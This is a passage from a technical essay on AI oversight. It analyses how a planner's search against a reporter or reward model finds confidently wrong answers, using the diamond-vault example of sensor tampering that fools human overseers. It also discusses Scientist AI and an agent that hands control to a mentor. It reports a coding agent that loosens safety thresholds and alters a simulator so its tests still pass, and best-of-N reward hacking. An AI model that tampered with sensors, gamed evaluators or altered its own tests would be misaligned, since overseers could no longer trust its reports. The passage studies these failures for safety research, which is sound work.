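The remaining approach looks for inputs that differ from the training data, regardless of how sure the model is. A detector scores each input and raises an alarm when the score passes a limit. The owner can set the limit so that, for example, only 5% of training cases cause an alarm. This keeps false alarms rare on familiar cases, but it does not guarantee how many dangerous cases the detector will catch.

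Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, examined the two most common families. One uses the model's own uncertainty, such as its highest probability or its entropy, and so has the same blind spot as the limits above. A classifier that knows only cats and dogs may be confident that an aeroplane is a dog. The other family uses the model's features, the numbers that a neural network computes just before its answer. If *φ*(*x*) stands for the features of an input, *μ*ₖ for their average in class *k* and Σ for how they vary together, the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class is

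*d*(*x*) = minₖ (*φ*(*x*) − *μ*ₖ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*φ*(*x*) − *μ*ₖ).

One abstention rule flags an input whose features are far from those of every class. It can miss unfamiliar inputs because a network has little reason to learn features that don't help with its task. Li and colleagues trained a network on pictures of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested whether this distance could pick out dogs. It scored 0.537, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, because the network could tell cats from trucks without learning features that separate cats from dogs.

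A human simulator would have the same weakness. To predict human judgments, it needs to represent a flicker, which a human would notice, but not slightly wrong shadows, which a human would ignore. A detector that uses its features may well catch partial tampering if it causes a flicker. A detector with finer features than the human's could do better, but not if the tampering replays a recording from the training data, because that video would resemble the training data more closely than a live one would.

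Detectors can examine the plan instead. A plan for complete tampering may contain steps unlike anything the weak AI did, and an alarm would then stop the theft. But a stronger AI's good plans will also be new. A detector that flags 5% of the training plans might flag nearly all of the stronger AI's plans, including the good ones, as the wary human did. It could also miss an attack whose steps look routine.

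Tuning does not easily fix this. When Li and colleagues used examples of the unusual inputs to choose the most informative features, detection improved by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the features that worked best for one kind of unusual input made detection worse for others. To choose the right features, the owner would need examples of complete tampering, which the data lacks. Examining the predictor's internal state is more promising.

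The table compares the rules for a reporter that simulates the trusting human.

| Rule | What it measures | Blocks partial tampering? | Blocks complete tampering? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on probability or entropy | How sure the human would be | Yes, if the reporter has learned the human's doubt | No |
| Ensemble disagreement | How much copies differ about the human's answer | Sometimes; not if all copies report the same doubt | No, if the copies share the human's mistake |
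| Conformal set | Which answers the human might give | Usually | No |
| Unusual-input detector on the video | How far the video is from training videos | Usually | No |
| Unusual-input detector on the plan | How far the plan is from training plans | If the plan looks new | If the plan looks new, but it also blocks good new plans |

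## How a planner's search finds the confident errors

Complete tampering may be rare. If only one plan in 10,000 fools the reporter completely, an owner who checked a few random plans would probably never find one. But a planner searches many plans and returns one that the reporter rates highly. So the owner needs to know the reporter's error rate on the plans the planner chooses, which can be much higher than its error rate on plans in general.

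Afrin and Shihab likewise argue that a useful guarantee for a panel of AI judges has to concern the candidate that the judges' scores select. They also distinguish errors that can change which candidate wins, by raising some scores more than others, from errors that add the same amount to every score. The second kind leaves the ranking unchanged, although it may push more candidates over a limit.

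### Choosing at random among approved plans

Suppose each plan the planner proposes has a 1 in 1,000 chance of really protecting the diamond, a 1 in 10,000 chance of complete tampering and a 1 in 100 chance of partial tampering. The rest fail in ways that anyone watching the video could see. The reporter simulates the trusting human, so it scores real protection above 95%, complete tampering at 99.8% and partial tampering at 69%. All numbers in this example are illustrative.

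A million proposals then contain about 1,000 plans that protect the diamond, 100 that tamper completely and 10,000 that tamper partially. If the owner picks at random among plans that score above 50%, all 11,100 are eligible and 10,100 are thefts, so the owner picks a theft about 91% of the time. With a limit of 95%, only 1,100 plans are eligible and 100 are thefts, so the owner picks a theft about 9% of the time.

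The rule has cut the share of bad choices to a tenth of what it was. An owner who tested it on random proposals would have good reason to be pleased.

But the result depends on how common real protection is. If only 1 plan in 100,000 protects the diamond, a million proposals contain 10 such plans and still contain 100 that tamper completely. The share of bad choices under the 95% limit rises to about 91%, although neither the reporter nor the limit has changed. In general, if *r* is the chance of real protection and *c* the chance of complete tampering, the share is

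*c* / (*c* + *r*).

Drawing more plans does not reduce this share. Researchers have found a similar limit when a language model generates many answers and a verifier picks one. *Cheap to Draw, Expensive to Trust* (2026) cites a proof that the verifier's errors limit the gains from repeated sampling. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) shows that the result depends on both those errors and coverage, which is roughly how well the generator covers the good answers. It adds that most earlier studies assumed an accurate verifier, which is rare in practice. Software tests, for instance, can miss unusual cases.

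### Choosing the highest score

A planner would normally choose the highest-scoring plan instead of a random one that passes. The outcome then depends on whether faked or real footage looks more reassuring.

There is some reason to expect the fake to score higher than a real defence. Suppose a real defence stops the robber 97 times in 100, and the camera shows the theft the other three times. The simulator averages over the possible videos, so the visible thefts lower its report to about 0.97 × 99.8%, or 96.8%. A plan that replaces the camera feed produces a clean video every time, so it scores 99.8%.

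If complete tampering always outscores real protection, the planner picks it whenever at least one such plan is among its *N* candidates. The chance of this is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)*ᴺ*.

The table uses the original rates, with real protection at 1 in 1,000.

| Candidates | Complete tampering scores highest | Real protection scores highest | Best score is below 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.0% | 9.4% | 89.6% |
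| 1,000 | 9.5% | 57.2% | 33.3% |
| 10,000 | 63.2% | 36.8% | under 0.1% |
| 100,000 | over 99.9% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

The 95% limit affects only the last column. If the best plan's score reaches the limit, the planner returns that plan, as it would without a limit. Otherwise, the owner withholds approval. The limit therefore prevents a bad choice in a third of searches with 1,000 candidates, but in almost none with 10,000, because the planner nearly always finds a plan that passes.

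A stricter limit can make things worse. At 99%, the rule would block the real defence, which scores 96.8%, but still approve the complete tampering, so every approved plan would be a theft.

More search helps at first, because a small search often finds no good plan. The chance that the planner returns real protection peaks at about 72%, when it compares about 2,400 plans. Beyond that, the chance falls as the search becomes more likely to find complete tampering.

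If real protection and complete tampering had the same score and the planner broke ties at random, the share of bad choices would stay at about 9%, or 91% where real protection is rarer, however many plans it compared. Ties would be common if the planner rounded the scores or used only "pass" and "fail". If it broke ties by cost, the cheaper kind of plan would win. If real footage scored higher than faked footage, more search would help the owner. With 10,000 candidates, the planner would return real protection more than 99.9% of the time. So the claim that more search increases the share of thefts depends on some fakes scoring higher than every real defence the planner finds.

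### Planners that learn from the scores

These calculations assume that the planner draws its proposals from the same source throughout. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) distinguishes this kind of selection from adaptation, in which a system repeatedly revises its weights or prompts against an unchanged scorer. Selection can exploit a scorer without any learning, while adaptation lets a successful exploit carry over from one search to the next, for example in a shared memory.

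Suppose the planner learns from earlier approvals to propose only plans like those that passed the 95% limit. About one in eleven of its proposals is then complete tampering, up from one in 10,000. If it picks the highest-scoring of 10 proposals, it picks complete tampering 61% of the time, and with 100 proposals it does so more than 99.9% of the time. Without that learning, it would need about 10,000 proposals to reach 61%.

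### Measurements of over-optimisation

Researchers have measured how selection against a learned evaluator goes wrong, mostly with reward models. In the classic experiment, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold standard" in place of human judges. They trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its preferences, then optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked the gold score.

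The gold score rose and then fell. To measure the amount of optimisation, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which describes how far the distribution of outputs has moved from the original model's. For choosing the best of *n* answers it is

KL = log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*,

and with *d* = √KL, the gold score followed

*R*(*d*) = *d*(*α* − *βd*).

Here *α* sets how steeply the score rises at first, and *β* sets how soon it turns down. The score peaks at *d* = *α*/(2*β*). Gao and colleagues chose this formula using searches of up to 1,000 answers, and it still fitted when they tested it on searches of up to 60,000.

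They mainly attribute the fall in the gold score to outputs unlike anything in the proxy's training data, where the link between the two scores weakens. Simple noise would not explain the fall. If the proxy equalled the gold score plus independent, well-behaved noise, optimisation would waste some effort on selecting lucky noise, but the gold score would keep rising.

Larger proxies and more training data raised the peak. Language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their peaks at almost the same KL divergence. This is some evidence that a more capable planner doesn't automatically exploit its evaluator more, though it covers only two model sizes.

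*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) proves that in a suitably hard case, the shortfall from choosing the highest-scoring of *N* answers is at least about 0.17 × *ε*√*N*, where *ε* measures the reward model's error. Quadrupling *N* doubles this lower bound. The proof relies on the same effect as the vault example, since an answer with a probability of at least 3/*N* has a better than 95% chance of appearing among *N* tries.

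Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, treat the search as a contest between the highest-scoring right answer and the highest-scoring wrong one. Suppose both kinds of score follow bell curves. If right answers have the higher average, *μ*꜀ > *μ*𝓌, but wrong answers have the wider spread, *σ*𝓌 > *σ*꜀, a small search favours right answers and a large one favours wrong answers. The turning point is at roughly

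*n*\* = exp[ (*μ*꜀ − *μ*𝓌)² / 2(*σ*𝓌 − *σ*꜀)² ].

For example, this is about 3,000 answers if the averages differ by 2 and the spreads by 0.5, and about 7 if the averages differ by only 1.

Yano and colleagues checked this pattern with six reward models and 10,000 answers to each of many mathematics and programming problems. Right answers scored higher on average, but the scores of wrong answers often varied more. An evaluator can therefore compare two typical answers well and still fail when picking one from thousands.

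More training data helps, but slowly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) repeated the 2022 design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, up to 300,000 comparisons and searches of up to 8,192 answers. The best achievable gain grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. At that rate, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the gain by only about 41%. The amount of optimisation the data can support also grows only logarithmically.

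The same effect appears in robotics. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) examines systems that propose several robot actions and pick the one with the best combined score for safety and success. As the number of candidates grew, the systems more often picked actions with over-optimistic scores.

#### The gap between the labels and the truth

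These results support the claim that search finds overrated candidates. They cannot show how quickly it would find complete tampering, because the experiments with a gold model treat that model's judgment as the truth. In the vault, the corresponding judgment is the human's, so a perfect human simulator would have no errors on this measure. Its score and the "gold" score would rise together while the planner moved towards plans that steal the diamond and fool the human.

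Gao and colleagues say the main limitation of their setup is that it leaves out the gap between the labels and what people actually want. As an example of this gap, they mention a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. They also do not expect their models to be capable of actively manipulating the proxy, and warn that their formulas might no longer hold once models are.

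The gap also weakens a common remedy, which is to collect fresh human feedback on the optimised outputs and retrain the reward model. Gao and colleagues calculate that, under simplifying assumptions, splitting the optimisation into *k* such rounds raises the final gold score by an amount proportional to log *k*. But when complete tampering fools the human, fresh labels only confirm that the plan was safe. (Ensembles of reporters have a similar weakness, since they can reduce individual errors but not the mistake they share.)

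### Searching less

If the planner's search finds the confident errors, the owner could use a weaker search. Christiano and colleagues set milder optimisation aside because they want to keep the powerful search and remove its incentive to tamper with sensors. An owner without a reliable reporter may still prefer the weaker search.

The simplest version stops at the first plan that passes the limit. If 1 in 1,000 proposals offers real protection, this takes about 900 proposals on average, and 91% of the accepted plans are safe. That is better than choosing the highest-scoring plan from any fixed number of candidates, which gives real protection at most 72% of the time. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* describes a similar finding for language models. A form of rejection sampling, which draws answers until one passes a test, avoids some of the problems with taking the best of *N*.

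Another version, called soft best-of-*N*, chooses a candidate at random with probability proportional to exp(*β* × score). A larger *β* makes this closer to always taking the highest-scoring candidate. If *β* is 16, a plan that scores 99.8% is only about 1.6 times as likely to be chosen as one that scores 96.8%. Among a very large number of plans that pass the 95% limit, soft selection would choose complete tampering about 14% of the time instead of almost always. In the robot experiments, soft selection among 75 candidates gave only a modest improvement, and no single *β* was best for both safe task completion and avoiding violations under every type of error.

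Deciding how much to search is harder. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) derives conditions under which too much optimisation must make results worse, and introduces HedgeTune, a method for finding the best amount. Yano and colleagues report that HedgeTune uses validation data. In the vault, humans would label those data and count complete tampering as a success, so HedgeTune could select a more extensive search.

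Yano and colleagues' stopping rule works without labels. It sorts the scores into a high group and a low group, treats the high group as right answers, and stops the search when it estimates that wrong answers are about to outscore right ones. On problems where larger searches hurt accuracy, it did better than ordinary selection and used less computation. But complete tampering would fall in the high group, alongside real protection, so the rule would treat it as a right answer.

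#### How much capability is safe

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proves that limited search can be better than either no search or unlimited search. The paper studies agents whose fixed objective scores outcomes regardless of the actions that led to them. The vault roughly fits this description because the reporter mostly judges the predicted video, though the simulated human also reads the plan.

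The danger comes from competence. A robot with random settings falls over and lies there, which is useless but fairly safe. A highly capable robot with an arbitrary goal might rearrange the world to suit it, which would be far worse. In one example, a coding agent runs an energy grid and tries to reduce the number of outages. It loosens the safety thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns, then alters the simulator so that its code still passes the tests.

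Their main theorem gives a lower limit on how much information about human preferences the objective must contain if a fully capable agent is to stay above a safety threshold *V*†:

information ≥ (1/*p*) × *D*(*V*† ‖ *q*).

Here *p* is the chance that a capable agent could bring about the most attainable outcome if it tried, and *q* is roughly the value the agent would achieve with an arbitrary goal. *D* is the KL divergence between two coins that land heads with probabilities *V*† and *q*. The factor 1/*p* arises because many safe outcomes will be unattainable, so the objective has to identify enough alternatives.

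The size of this requirement depends heavily on the assumptions. With *V*† = 0.5, *q* = 0.01 and *p* at one in a million, it is about 2.3 million bits, or less than 300 kilobytes. But Marklund and colleagues suggest that describing a single outcome for a coding agent might take terabytes, and that the agent might need millions or billions of them. The theorem also assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other. An extension allows perfect generalisation within groups of similar outcomes but none between groups. A reporter that had learned what a stolen diamond is could generalise much more widely, so the theorem does not show that a safe reporter is infeasible.

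The positive result, called Goldilocks' law, is that however little information the objective may contain, some objective within that limit, combined with some level of optimisation, does better than acting in ignorance. The proof needs only that some uninformed actions turn out better than others, but it doesn't give the owner a way to find the right level of optimisation.

Weaker search also can't make up for a shortage of good plans. If 1 in 100,000 plans provides real protection, the first plan that passes is a theft 91% of the time. Choosing the highest-scoring plan is even worse, because the chance of real protection never exceeds about 3.5%, however many candidates there are.

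### A planner that knows more than the predictor

Another response is to give the reporter access to whatever the planner has computed. In the comments on the forum post *Is ELK enough?*, one participant argued that a planner separate from the predictor has information about how and why it chose a series of actions, while the predictor receives only the actions. The participant compared this to plagiarism, which is easy to commit but hard to detect from the finished text. If the predictor has not inferred a plan's purpose, even a perfect translation of the predictor's internal state will omit that purpose.

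Another participant asked why the planner would be pushed toward plans that look good but are secretly bad, since it chooses according to the reporter's answer. The participant suggested that the search might exploit errors in the predictor's own understanding rather than in the reporter, which the discussion assumed to be conservative if it is the direct translator.

That assumption applies only to a direct translator, which reports the predictor's uncertainty. It gives no reason to trust a human simulator's answers.

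The search can go wrong even if the planner has no secret knowledge. A brute-force planner contains no information about why the best score is highest, and it still returns complete tampering at the rates in the table above. A learned planner could also contain knowledge. Christiano and colleagues note that realistic planners may include learned models that suggest actions or estimate how promising a position is, and that in practice people would want to elicit the knowledge in each of these too.

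The proposed remedy was a single network that does most of its computation in shared layers and has separate small outputs for predicting, planning and reporting. The reporter could then read the knowledge the planner used. Designers could also feed the planner's internal activity directly into the reporter.

One objection was that the shared layers already take the plan as an input, so the planner would be choosing actions from a computation that starts with those actions. The answer was to build the plan step by step, with a network that takes the actions chosen so far, starting with none, and proposes the next one. *Is ELK enough?* accepts that its examples would not really apply to such a design, and that they show a difficulty for cases where nobody has access to the planner.

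Sharing computation would let a direct translator report facts that only the planner had worked out, but a human simulator would not use them, so the share of bad choices in the vault example would stay the same. Sharing might even make the search more efficient, because the planner could use the predictor's model of the cameras when proposing plans.

### When the predictor itself is fooled

In the cases so far, the predictor has represented the tampering but the reporter has left it out. If the predictor itself is wrong about what happens, even a direct translator can confidently approve a theft.

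*Is ELK enough?* describes a plan that feeds every sensor the readings it would have shown if nobody had acted. An efficient predictor might then stop tracking the real diamond and reuse its variable for the diamond shown in the false readings. A direct translator that reads this variable would answer that the diamond is in the vault, whatever has happened to the real one.

The owner could ask instead whether someone has tampered with the sensors, a fact that the predictor still has to represent. But the post describes another plan that builds a new AI system smarter than the predictor. The predictor can't work out what this system will do, only that the camera will show a normal room, much as someone playing the chess champion Magnus Carlsen can predict that they'll lose but not which moves he'll make. So the predictor may not represent the tampering either. The owner would have to ask whether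 the plan creates an AI system that *could* tamper with the sensors.

In both cases, the post gives a question that would expose the problem, but it raises the concern that an owner might need to know a long list of such questions in advance. It does not claim that predictors of this kind are likely. One commenter asked why the owner's safety methods had not applied to building the new system.

ARC does not count these cases as failures of the reporter, because the model doesn't "know" the better answer. A commenter defended this limit by arguing that an AI system can't use information it lacks to carry out a betrayal. That is a good reply for a single system, but it is weaker if a separate planner has the information. A brute-force search can also find a harmful plan even if nothing in the system represents the harm.

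The two failures need different repairs. When the reporter is a human simulator, the predictor's internal state contains the missing fact, and a better reporter could extract it. When the predictor itself is wrong, that fact isn't there to extract, so the predictor has to improve. Ordinary experience will sometimes help. If the predictor predicts that a plan will protect the diamond and the camera then shows an empty pedestal, the mismatch reveals the error and provides new training data. But if the predictor is right about the video and wrong only about the events behind it, there is no mismatch to train it on.

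A planner's search will find the predictor's errors too. Suppose the reporter is a direct translator, and the predictor is badly wrong about one plan in 100,000, rating it safer than any real defence. A planner that picks the highest-scoring of 100,000 candidates will then choose such a plan about 63% of the time. An abstention rule is more likely to help here than with a human simulator, because a direct translator would report any doubt the predictor had.

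## The argument that a cautious predictor's confident answers can be trusted

A planner defeats the abstention rule by finding cases where the reporter is confident but wrong. If the reporter never gave a false answer with high confidence, the rule would work as intended, and the owner could accept a reporter that was often unsure. Yoshua Bengio argues that AI developers can build such a system and that this is enough for safety, provided people don't act when the system is unsure. On his view, they don't have to elicit everything it knows.

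Bengio calls the proposed system Scientist AI and founded a nonprofit, LawZero, to build it. Its core is a model that estimates how probable a statement is, given all its training data. It is meant to resemble a scientist who tries to explain observations and has no stake in what happens next. In the vault, it would serve as both the predictor and the reporter, because the same model represents the world and answers questions about it.

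### True, false or unknown

In the 2025 talk that set out the argument, Bengio starts with a model that answers "true" if its probability for a statement is close to 1, "false" if it is close to 0, and "unknown" otherwise. Trainers give it only statements whose truth they are sure of, such as proved theorems. With enough data and computation, it learns which other statements follow from these. It may even find methods of deduction that people lack.

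It may also generalise less far. In the worst case, according to Bengio, the model confirms only what humans would say one can deduce, and answers "unknown" to everything else, including some things it knows. The owner then learns nothing about the truth from an "unknown", but can still trust a "true" or a "false". The owner may miss a good plan because the model withheld knowledge, but won't lose the diamond that way.

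This worst case resembles a human simulator, except that the model repeats only human deductions. The human who watches a clean video infers that the diamond is safe, with 99.8% confidence in the earlier example, but doesn't deduce it. In their 2026 framework, Bengio and colleagues count a statement as deducible only if the evidence brings its probability to exactly 0 or 1. No video can do that while tampering remains possible, so the guarantee for deducible statements doesn't cover the owner's question.

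Bengio proposes asking how probable harm is given the data, instead of whether a plan will cause harm, which nobody can deduce today. The statement "given the data, the probability of harm is between 0.90 and 0.95" is already either true or false, because the data and the model's starting assumptions determine that probability. One could calculate it with enough computation.

Let *Pₙ* be the exact posterior after *n* training records and *Q* the model's estimate of it. If the two differ by at most *δ*, then

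*ℓ* + *δ* < *Q* < *h* − *δ* implies *ℓ* < *Pₙ* < *h*.

For example, an owner who wants the posterior probability of theft to be below 5%, and who trusts the model to within 2 percentage points, should approve a plan only if the model's estimate is below 3%. If the model is that accurate, the posterior for any approved plan is below 5%, but the diamond can still be stolen, through bad luck or because the data were misleading.

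### Claims and facts in the training text

Much of what people write is false, so a model that learns to continue their text also learns to repeat their mistakes. Bengio and colleagues propose to turn each source into a true record, marked as either a factual observation or a communication act. A factual observation records a directly measured value, the output of a computation or a proved statement. A communication act records that someone said something, along with the source, place and time.

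Most text would go into the second category. For example, the Flat Earth Society claims on its website that the Earth constantly accelerates upward, and the record would state only that the society made this claim in 2025. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Scientist AI* that if such claims flooded the internet, the model would learn more about the people who make them without having to accept that the Earth is flat.

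Wrong labels penalise an honest reporter, which is one of the problems that favoured the human simulator. Treating each label as a record of what a guard said avoids this problem. The record "the guard said at 10 p.m. that the diamond was safe" is true whether or not the diamond was there. The model only has to explain why the guard said it, and one possible explanation is that the footage was fake.

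The model explains its records with latent variables, statements whose truth the records don't directly show. A component called the Explainer generates these statements, and the model assigns each one a probability. Whenever someone claims *x*, the Explainer must include "*x* is true" among the possible explanations. Training therefore makes the model estimate whether *x* is true, even in fields with few direct measurements.

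Users can then ask either what somebody would say or whether something is true. Bengio explains that the first kind of question returns what a person would write, as with an ordinary language model. The second is supposed to return the model's own estimate. The model would therefore contain a human simulator and, if the design works, a direct translator, and the form of the question would determine which is used. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest that a public version might be safe if it accepted only factual questions and none about how agents would behave.

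### What the caution result assumes

Bengio and colleagues call a model epistemically cautious if it rarely claims more confidence than the posterior supports. For a chosen level *ρ*, the model fails on a question if

*Q* > 1 − *ρ*/2 but *Pₙ* < 1 − *ρ*, or *Q* < *ρ*/2 but *Pₙ* > *ρ*.

When *ρ* is 0.1, for example, the model fails on a question if it gives "safe" a probability above 95% and the posterior gives it less than 90%. The model is cautious if, for every *ρ*, the share of deployment questions it fails on approaches zero as training continues.

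In every failure, *Q* and *Pₙ* differ by more than *ρ*/2. Bengio and colleagues assume that *Q* converges to *Pₙ*, meaning that a margin *δₜ* shrinks to zero and so does the share of deployment questions on which the two differ by more than *δₜ*. Once *δₜ* is below *ρ*/2, every failure is one of those questions, so failures must become rare too. The result shows that convergence would make failures rare for someone who sets a confidence limit, but it doesn't show that any particular training method converges.

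The argument also concerns only the share of questions on which the model is overconfident, so it doesn't guarantee that any particular answer can be trusted. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that after any finite amount of training, the model may still be overconfident on rare questions. They compare this to a well-established scientific theory that fails when an experiment tests new conditions. A planner that searches many plans is likely to find questions on which the model is overconfident.

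One could apply the assumption only to the plans the planner finally selects, but it would then be much stronger. The planner selects plans because the model rates them highly, so it would look for new errors after each round of training. With unlimited computation, there would be no errors left to find, because the exact posterior is the only answer that minimises the training loss, but an owner with limited computation doesn't have that protection. Bengio said in the talk that designers must also make sure agents don't exploit weaknesses in the model that checks them.

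### What a camera measures

Even a model that matched the posterior perfectly would protect the diamond only if the posterior assigned enough probability to the tampering. That depends partly on what the training data record as fact.

A camera's output is a directly measured value, so "Camera 3 recorded these pixels at 10 p.m." is a factual observation, true whether the picture is live or a replay. "The diamond was on the pedestal at 10 p.m." is a conclusion someone draws from the pixels. If the marking process distinguishes such observations from conclusions, even complete tampering cannot put a false fact into the data.

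But people often record measurements as if they were facts about the world. Friedl and colleagues describe an AI system that answers questions about the weather using reports from a weather station. The station's wind gauge jams and always reads zero. A record stating that there was no wind may then be false, even though the gauge did read zero.

Bengio and colleagues don't draw this line very sharply. They give "The Earth orbits the Sun" as an example of a verified fact, although it isn't a single measurement, a computation or a proof. If other well-supported conclusions also counted as verified facts, "the diamond was safe" might count as one after a clean video. The posterior would then treat a human's judgment as certain, which would bring back the problem the marking was meant to solve.

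The framework sets requirements for the marking process but doesn't include an algorithm for it. Bengio and colleagues expect occasional mistakes and recommend that the system abstain more often when a mistake could be dangerous.

### What "the diamond is safe" refers to

Strict marking creates another difficulty if the data contain only pixels and people's remarks, because such data don't directly record where the diamond is. Something else has to ensure that "the diamond is safe" refers to the diamond itself and not, for example, to what an observer would conclude.

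Bengio and colleagues expect a statement's meaning to come from the many records it helps explain. Suppose a guard watching faked footage says at 10 p.m. that the diamond is safe, a dealer offers it for sale at midnight, and the police find the pedestal empty in the morning. The diamond's real location and the faked footage together explain all three events, while a variable that means "the diamond looks safe on camera" explains only the guard's remark.

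They assume that, with enough data, the causal models that dominate the posterior will typically include factual variables like this one, and that these variables will be central to the explanations. They also argue that a variable with a hidden, different meaning would take longer to describe and would explain the data less compactly.

This gives Scientist AI an advantage over a reporter that learns only from human answers about one vault. But the records come from cases where somebody eventually noticed something wrong. The model could represent the diamond's real location and still take "the diamond is safe" to mean "a well-informed person would eventually conclude that the diamond is safe". The two meanings differ only when the tampering fools even that person, and no human report identifies such a case. This is the problem of better simulators again, although the search for compact explanations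 gives some reason to expect the model to learn the ordinary meaning.

The argument also assumes that the model will have semantic coverage, which means it doesn't confidently exclude the intended meaning of a statement unless the data deductively rule it out. If the model is uncertain about which meaning is right, its answer should reflect that.

This would help the owner a great deal. Suppose the model recognises that a plan involves complete tampering. Under the intended meaning, the probability that the diamond is safe is 1%, and under the human meaning it is 99.8%. If the model gives the intended meaning a weight of *w*, its answer is

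0.01*w* + 0.998(1 − *w*).

This falls below 95% once *w* is greater than about 5%. A good plan that scores 99% under one meaning and 99.8% under the other would pass whatever the weight. So even a model that mostly misunderstood the question could block the theft and approve the real defence, which a model that copied a wary human could not do. (The numbers are illustrative.)

A human simulator gives no weight to the intended meaning. Semantic coverage assumes that this won't happen, but the original problem was to find a training method that prevents it.

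Bengio and colleagues treat these assumptions as engineering premises that developers should test. The tests could compare answers to factual questions with answers to questions about what people claim, or check whether answers stay consistent when someone paraphrases or translates a statement. Bengio also suggests comparing the meanings of the model's variables with those an ordinary language model would give them, because he can't rule out that the meanings will drift. These tests could expose many misunderstandings. But an ordinary language model learns from human text, so it may be a poor guide to cases where every human would be fooled.

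### Knowledge the model cannot put into words

Bengio and colleagues say their design only partly solves the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. The Explainer must state which latent variables it relies on, and their probabilities feed into the final answer. If an explanation sounds plausible but doesn't support the conclusion, the probabilities will be inconsistent, and training penalises that inconsistency. For a plan that tampers with the camera, a good explanation would include the statement "the plan replaces the camera feed".

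But the network may contain information that it can't express in such statements. Bengio and colleagues argue that their safety guarantees don't require developers to extract all of it. They also note that a model can meet their definition of caution even if some of its deductions stay hidden.

Hidden knowledge does no harm if it only leads the model to answer "unknown" about a safe plan. The danger arises when the network detects the tampering but cannot express it, and everything it can express suggests that the diamond is safe. The model might then answer "safe" with 99.8% confidence. If the posterior gives "safe" only 1%, this answer violates the definition of caution. Such answers are rare under the assumption that the model converges to the posterior.

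### The guardrail and the errors outside its scope

The guardrail gets its estimates of harm from the same model. For a harm *H* that the designers specify, such as the loss of the diamond, it calculates

Δ = logit *Q*(*H* | release) − logit *Q*(*H* | withhold),

where logit *p* = ln[*p*/(1 − *p*)], and it treats a negative result as zero. If Δ reaches a limit *α*, the system returns no prediction.

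Suppose the limit is 0.7, roughly a doubling of the odds, and the chance of theft is 1% if the owner does nothing. If the model correctly gives the plan a 99% chance of theft, Δ is about 9.2 and the guardrail blocks it. If the model instead gives the human's estimate of 0.2%, Δ is zero and the plan passes. The guardrail has no other source of information about the diamond, so it can't correct this mistake.

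The main safety theorem in the 2026 framework addresses a different danger, which is that training might produce a model whose answers steer people towards harm. It states that

Pr(dangerous model) ≤ *C* × *R*.

Here *R* is the largest share of dangerous models among randomly initialised models with similar losses, and *C* limits how much training can increase that share. Bengio and colleagues argue that *R* is small because the harms they consider require many coordinated errors or very large ones. They argue that *C* is small because training never rewards a model for the consequences of its answers.

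In one of their examples, the guardrail checks a mental-health chatbot. For the chatbot to cause widespread harm, the guardrail would have to miss 100 dangerous replies to each of 100 users. If each miss had a 1% chance and the misses were independent, the chance of all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. The theorem doesn't assume independence, but the calculation shows why they expect coordinated errors to be rare.

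The vault is different because one wrong answer is enough to lose the diamond, and a planner's search can find that answer. A model that misunderstood "the diamond is safe" would also make many related errors because of that misunderstanding, so the errors would not be unlikely just because there were many of them.

Bengio and colleagues exclude honest, uncoordinated mistakes that result from too little data or computation. They also measure safety relative to the posterior, not to what will actually happen. If the data contain nothing about how a transistor fault could corrupt a camera, even the exact posterior may underestimate the danger. Their simplest safety result therefore requires that the model converge to the posterior and that a guardrail using the exact posterior keep the total risk low enough. A limit on each answer doesn't guarantee that the total risk stays low enough, because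 many small increases can add up.

### Whether the impossibility theorems apply

Friedl and colleagues apply their impossibility theorems to Scientist AI, citing the earlier design by Bengio, Cohen and colleagues in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). Francis Rhys Ward co-wrote both the impossibility paper and the 2026 framework, but not the 2025 paper.

The two positions are compatible. The theorem for perfect training labels applies only to training methods that do not distinguish between equally capable models. In the 2026 framework, only the exact posterior minimises the training loss, so a model that reaches the minimum must match it even in answers about things that nobody observed. A method that could fully minimise this loss would therefore distinguish between equally capable models.

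But nobody can compute the exact posterior for a model this broad. In practice, developers would have to train on recorded data and check that the model's answers are consistent. Two models that understood "the diamond is safe" differently might fit the data and pass the consistency checks equally well. If nothing else in the training favoured the honest one, the theorem's warning would apply. Bengio and colleagues rely on a preference for compact causal explanations to favour the honest model. The theorem allows for such a preference but doesn't address how well it would work, because the theorem assumes that the meaning of each variable is already agreed.

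There is little experimental evidence so far. LawZero (2026) announced in July that Nvidia had donated computing resources for training and evaluating the main components of Scientist AI at scale. The podcast host Rob Wiblin, introducing an interview with Bengio, mentions critics who doubt that the approach would be as technically solid in practice as in theory, or would arrive in time to matter.

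### An agent that hands control to a mentor

Another design bases caution on how unfamiliar a situation is. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) studies an agent that learns to earn rewards between 0 and 1 but treats a reward as low as −*L* as possible. Once the agent regularly earns high rewards, an unfamiliar action could raise its reward only slightly but lower it a great deal. If the best value it expects falls to −1 or below, a trusted mentor, which may be a person or another AI system, takes over.

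A large *L* makes the agent very cautious. Even if it otherwise expects the maximum reward, its expected value falls to −1 when the chance of receiving −*L* from then on reaches 2/(*L* + 1). If *L* is 999, that chance is only 0.2%.

Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent eventually does about as well as its best mentor, or better, at almost every step, while it asks for help less and less often. They also prove a safety result. Let *E* be an event that a computer program can detect from the agent's history, and let *K*(*E*) be the length in bits of the shortest program that does so. If

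*L* ≥ 2^(*K*(*E*) + *C*),

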